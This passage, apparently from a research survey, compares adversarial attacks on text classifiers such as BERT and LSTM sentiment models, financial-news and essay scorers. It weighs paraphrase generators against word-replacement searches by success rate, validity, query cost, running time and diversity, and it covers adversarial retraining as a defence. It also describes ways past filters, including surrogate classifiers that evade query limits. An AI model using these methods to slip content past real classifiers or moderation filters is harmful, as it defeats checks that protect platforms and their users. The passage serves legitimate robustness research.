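*Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring* (2024) applies the same filter to essays, treating each score as a class. This is harder because a clumsy phrase could lower the score an essay deserves without changing its meaning.

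### Success multiplied by validity

If an attack returns one rewrite per text, multiplying its success rate by its validity estimates how often it produces a valid adversarial example. Only attacks in the same group of the table are comparable, because the victims, texts and rating questions differ between groups.

| Experiment | Attack | Success | Validity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32% |
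| | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 14% |
| Film reviews, BERT | StyleAdv | 91.5% | 49.5% | 45% |
| | SCPN | 52.8% | 43% | 23% |
| Financial news | Trained T5 paraphraser | 88.1% | 59% | 52% |
| | Strongest search | 91.2% | 50% | 46% |
| | Untrained paraphraser | about 11% | 100% | 11% |
| Yelp reviews, BERT | PLAT | 98.4% | 77.1% | 76% |
| | MAYA | 97.0% | 53.5% | 52% |
| | CLARE | about 97% | 49.8% | 48% |

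The untrained paraphraser has perfect validity but rarely fools the victim classifier, so it ranks last in its group. On Yelp reviews, the three attacks have nearly the same success rate, and almost all of the difference between them comes from validity.

Small samples make some of these comparisons unreliable. SCPN's validity on the LSTM comes from 100 examples, so its 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points. With that margin, SCPN's product is between 29% and 36% and back-translation's is between 12% and 16%, so SCPN's lead is fairly secure. The financial ratings cover only 41 original sentences. Even if each rating is independent, the trained paraphraser's product could range from 39% to 65% and the strongest search's from 32% to 60%.

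The paraphraser's 52% also combines results from two decoding methods. If we use only the success rate of the method the raters judged, the product is 47%, practically the same as the search's 46%.

The product can also be too low when an attack finds several successful rewrites of the same text, since only one needs to be valid. If each rewrite independently had a 59% chance of being valid, at least one of three would be valid 93% of the time (1 − 0.41³). But rewrites of one sentence often use the same trick, such as calling job cuts a benefit, so they are likely to be valid or invalid together. The true figure for the trained paraphraser with ordinary beam search could still be well above 52%, up to its success rate of 88.1%, but the attacker would have to read the rewrites and pick out a valid one.

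## Queries, running time and variety of examples

The trained T5 paraphraser needed 48 queries per film review, and the strongest search needed 976. Each text also takes computing time, a generator needs training beforehand, and using a hosted model incurs fees (1.5 to 7 cents per text for the GPT-4o attacks that respond to failure). The most practical attack depends on whether the attacker is short of queries, time or money, and on how many texts there are to attack.

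### How many texts repay the training

Suppose training takes T queries and the trained generator then uses q queries per text. A search needs no training but uses s queries per text. For N texts, the generator needs T + qN queries in total and the search needs sN, so the generator is cheaper if

N > T / (s − q).

With s = 976, q = 48 and an illustrative T of one million, the break-even point is 1,000,000 / (976 − 48), or about 1,080 texts.

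Roth and colleagues don't report T, but their appendix gives enough detail about training to estimate it. With 2,972 training texts and 367 validation texts, each pass through the film reviews produces 2,972 + 48 × (2,972 + 367), or about 163,000, rewrites. This is an upper limit on the queries per pass, because a rewrite that fails the automatic checks gets no reward whatever the victim predicts, so the attacker needn't submit it. The maximum was 100 passes, but training ended sooner if the success rate on the validation texts fell below its running median. Run times ranged from about 4 to 64 hours on one GPU. If the longest runs used all 100 passes, the shortest ended after about six, though the decoding method also affected the time. T was therefore probably between 1 million (six passes) and 16 million (100 passes) per run.

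| Training queries | Break-even against the strongest search | Break-even against TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| One pass (163,000) | 176 texts | 41,000 texts |
| One million | 1,080 texts | 250,000 texts |
| 100 passes (16.3 million) | 17,600 texts | 4.1 million texts |
| Three runs of 100 passes (49 million) | 52,800 texts | 12.2 million texts |

The last row is relevant because the published result is from the best of three runs. The strongest search used about 350,000 queries to attack all 359 test reviews, roughly as many as the paraphraser used in two passes of training. In the experiment, the paraphraser almost certainly used more queries overall.

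About 87% of the queries in each training pass go to the 48 rewrites of every training text, which are used only to update the baseline in the reward. Using a running average of recent rewards as the baseline instead, as in DANCin SEQ2SEQ, would reduce a pass to about 20,600 queries, but might make training less stable.

The paraphraser uses only four fewer queries per text than TextFooler, which used 52 per review. This comparison slightly understates the paraphraser's advantage because it succeeds more often. Per successful attack, TextFooler used about 77 queries and the paraphraser 56. The paraphraser could also stop at its first success instead of always submitting 48 candidates. If that reduced q to 20, the queries saved would offset one million training queries after about 31,000 texts, still three times the number of reviews in the dataset.

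Search attacks also no longer need many queries. Liang and colleagues report that PivotAttack fooled ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, on 51.1% of short film reviews with at most 100 queries per text and without using confidence scores. Against a convolutional network on Yelp reviews, it succeeded on only 12.9%, the same rate as the best rival attack.

All these figures assume that the victim stays the same. If its owner replaces it after M texts, the generator uses an average of q + T/M queries per text. With T at one million and an update after every 500 texts, that is 2,048 queries, more than twice as many as the strongest search uses. Retraining the generator might take fewer queries than starting again, since the old and new victims probably share some weaknesses, but the attacker would still need some training queries after each update.

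Submission limits can rule out training an attack model. An account that can post 100 times a day would need 27 years to make a million queries. An attacker who knows the victim's training data can avoid the limit by training a surrogate classifier and querying that instead, as *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* points out. Training the attack model then requires computing time rather than queries to the victim, but the rewrites that fool the surrogate must also fool the victim.

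### Learning saves queries even for word replacement

XARELLO (2024), the word-replacement attack that trains in advance, shows that an attack can save queries without rewriting whole sentences. It assumes that the attacker targets the same victim many times and can see its confidence scores. According to Przybyła and colleagues, training in advance can greatly reduce the number of queries needed afterwards, but may not be possible if the victim changes often.

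Two other word-replacement attacks, ATGSL and RL-ATTACK, were run both with and without training, which gives an idea of how many queries learning can save. Training reduced the queries made by ATGSL's generator by about a third. It reduced RL-ATTACK's queries by 28% on one entailment dataset and by half on another, but did not reduce them on a third dataset.

Most of the T5 paraphraser's efficiency also comes from attack training. Larger edits can still help when queries are scarce, even without training against the victim, as TREPAT's whole rephrasings do.

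### Measured running times

Yoo and colleagues use the number of queries as a proxy for running time, but an attack also spends time proposing words and checking candidates. Li and colleagues found that BERT-Attack was three times as fast as TextFooler, partly because it makes fewer queries and partly because it doesn't run a sentence encoder on its candidates.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) give the best comparison of the two families in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*. They timed four attacks on the same type of GPU, using Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. They first tuned each attack to reduce an LSTM's accuracy from 97% to about 75%, so that they could compare the speed of similarly effective attacks.

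| Attack | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| TYC | 1.2 |
| TextFooler | 1.0 |
| HotFlip | 0.3 |
| Trained generator | 0.03 |

The generator is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Xu and colleagues trained it first to copy reviews and then, with white-box access to the victim, to change them so that the victim makes mistakes. After training, it makes no queries and is the fastest attack in the table. The final version copies most words and writes new ones only where the victim's attention weights are highest, so its output is close to word replacement. In one review, it changed "avoid" to "canceling" and nothing else.

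The generator's time of 0.03 seconds per review excludes training. It saves 0.97 seconds per review compared with TextFooler, so it has to process about 3,700 reviews to make up for each hour of training. The generator also needed several modifications before its output was usable. Two annotators agreed that an early version had kept the original sentiment in only 12% of examples, compared with 68% for the final version.

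The generator by Ren and colleagues took 0.014 seconds per text, compared with 0.7 seconds for FGSM, which shifts word vectors along the gradient. When training time is included, the generator becomes faster overall than FGSM after about 5,200 short reviews, and faster than TextBugger after about 100,000.

Roth and colleagues write that a trained generator, such as the T5 paraphraser, needs a few milliseconds while a search can take minutes or hours, but they time neither. A few milliseconds seems optimistic, since the two generators above took 14 and 30 milliseconds to write a single text, and the paraphraser has to write 48 texts and check them.

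Training the paraphraser took 4 to 64 GPU hours. If it saved one second per text, roughly TextFooler's running time in the table, it would need to process 14,400 to 230,000 texts to make up the training time. If it saved 15.8 seconds per review, the running time of a slow search such as Rewrite and Rollback, the range would fall to about 900 to 14,600. These figures are rough because the timings come from different machines.

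Faster attacks also tend to be weaker. *TH-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on detectors of AI-written text, found that the more effective methods usually needed much more computation and damaged the text more. Allowing a given attack to change more words likewise made it more effective, but increased the computation and the damage to the text.

### Near-copies and how to count them

A generator can return many successful rewrites of one text, but they may all be minor variations of each other, because beam search favours the most probable sentences and these tend to share most of their words. Two of the trained paraphraser's successful rewrites of the review about "unlikable characters" are 17 words long, end with "but there is something" and differ in only two words. One has "unlikable" and "feeling" where the other has "unlovable" and "sense". For the sentence about cutting ten jobs,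 sampling produced only four different candidates out of 48. In three, the company "has succeeded in" reducing, decreasing or cutting the jobs, and the fourth is the first of these with a space missing.

Researchers have measured variety in three main ways, and near-copies or bad text can mislead each of them.

Roth and colleagues measure the variety of successful rewrites by grouping them by meaning. They turn each rewrite into an embedding, reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions, and run an algorithm that finds dense groups. The score is the number of groups, counting each rewrite that belongs to none as its own group. Swapping in a synonym hardly changes the embedding, so near-copies should end up in the same group. But a garbled sentence that resembles no other rewrite can add to the score.

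The same team counted the distinct pairs of neighbouring words the paraphraser produced in each evaluation on the training texts. The two 17-word rewrites have 16 pairs each and share 12. High-diversity beam search produced the most distinct pairs, followed by low-diversity beam search, but some of the extra pairs from high-diversity search were probably just bad English.

Ren and colleagues count a text as unique if it shares less than 80% of its four-word sequences with any other single text. This test works poorly for short texts. A text of n words has n − 3 such sequences, and changing one word in the middle of a sentence replaces up to four of them, so a single changed word can make any text shorter than 23 words "unique". The two 17-word rewrites share only six of their 14 sequences and would easily count as different. The finding that over 70% of a million generated texts were unique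 is therefore more informative for long IMDB reviews than for short ones.

### Getting several examples from a search

Search attacks usually return one example, but this is a design choice. Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode for greedy and beam search stops as soon as the best candidate fools the victim classifier. Other candidates from the same step may fool it too, and the attack could return them without further queries. But in a greedy search they would differ only in the last word changed.

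To find substantially different examples, a search would have to continue after its first success and avoid repeating what it has found. It could restart from the original text and ban the replacements it used before, or reject candidates too similar to earlier successes. BeamAttack already collects about ten successful texts before choosing one, but it doesn't require them to differ much. Roth and colleagues note that there is little research on finding further examples efficiently.

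If each of k examples costs as much as the first and the generator's q queries also yield k different ones, the break-even point becomes

N > T / (ks − q).

If training takes one million queries and each text needs five examples, the generator uses fewer queries in total than the strongest search after about 210 texts, and fewer than TextFooler after about 4,700. For a single example per text, the figures are 1,080 and 250,000. Searching for five examples might take fewer queries than assumed here, because TextFooler could reuse its word ranking, or more, because the best replacements would no longer be available. The generator has this advantage only if its 48 candidates contain five different ideas, which ordinary beam search often won't provide.

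### When variety matters

An attacker who wants to get one message past a filter needs only one valid rewrite. Variety matters more to someone retraining a classifier, because a classifier trained on many examples of the same trick may learn to recognize only that trick.

Xu and colleagues compared ways of retraining their LSTM classifier. For HotFlip and TextFooler, they added one adversarial example per training text. In the joint method, the generator and classifier trained together, so the classifier kept receiving new examples. Without retraining, the classifier's accuracy was 74% to 75% under each of the four attacks. The table shows how each method changed this accuracy, in percentage points.

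| Attack | Retrained on HotFlip examples | Retrained on TextFooler examples | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TYC | −5.8 | −2.2 | +0.7 |
| HotFlip | −14.1 | +4.8 | +21.8 |
| TextFooler | −7.2 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Generator | +9.2 | +12.3 | +16.0 |

Joint training gave the best result in every comparison, but it raised accuracy under TextFooler by only 2.9 points. Retraining on HotFlip's examples made the classifier more vulnerable to HotFlip, and Xu and colleagues suspect the examples were too poor. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the generator also adapted during training and produced better text than HotFlip.

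Ren and colleagues compared equal numbers of rewritten reviews and reviews written from scratch, and the two gave similar accuracy on new adversarial examples. But the training set had only about 8,000 short reviews to rewrite, so getting enough successful attacks meant putting more weight on fooling the victim classifier, which made the text less fluent. Writing reviews from scratch avoided this problem.

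Retraining on several kinds of attack also adds variety, but it takes more compute. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* combined four kinds, and retraining a three-billion-parameter reward model on them took about 36 GPU hours. Testing such a model with a long beam search over token swaps took another 24 GPU hours.

Variety also matters in an audit, which aims to list a classifier's weaknesses. An auditor who works for the classifier's owner can usually make as many queries as the hardware allows, so a slow search is less of a problem. The main limit is the time people have to read the results, and dozens of rewrites ending in "but there is something" reveal only one weakness. Roth and colleagues had the same difficulty with their human ratings, and used the clusters to select roughly 6 to 12 rewrites of each original.
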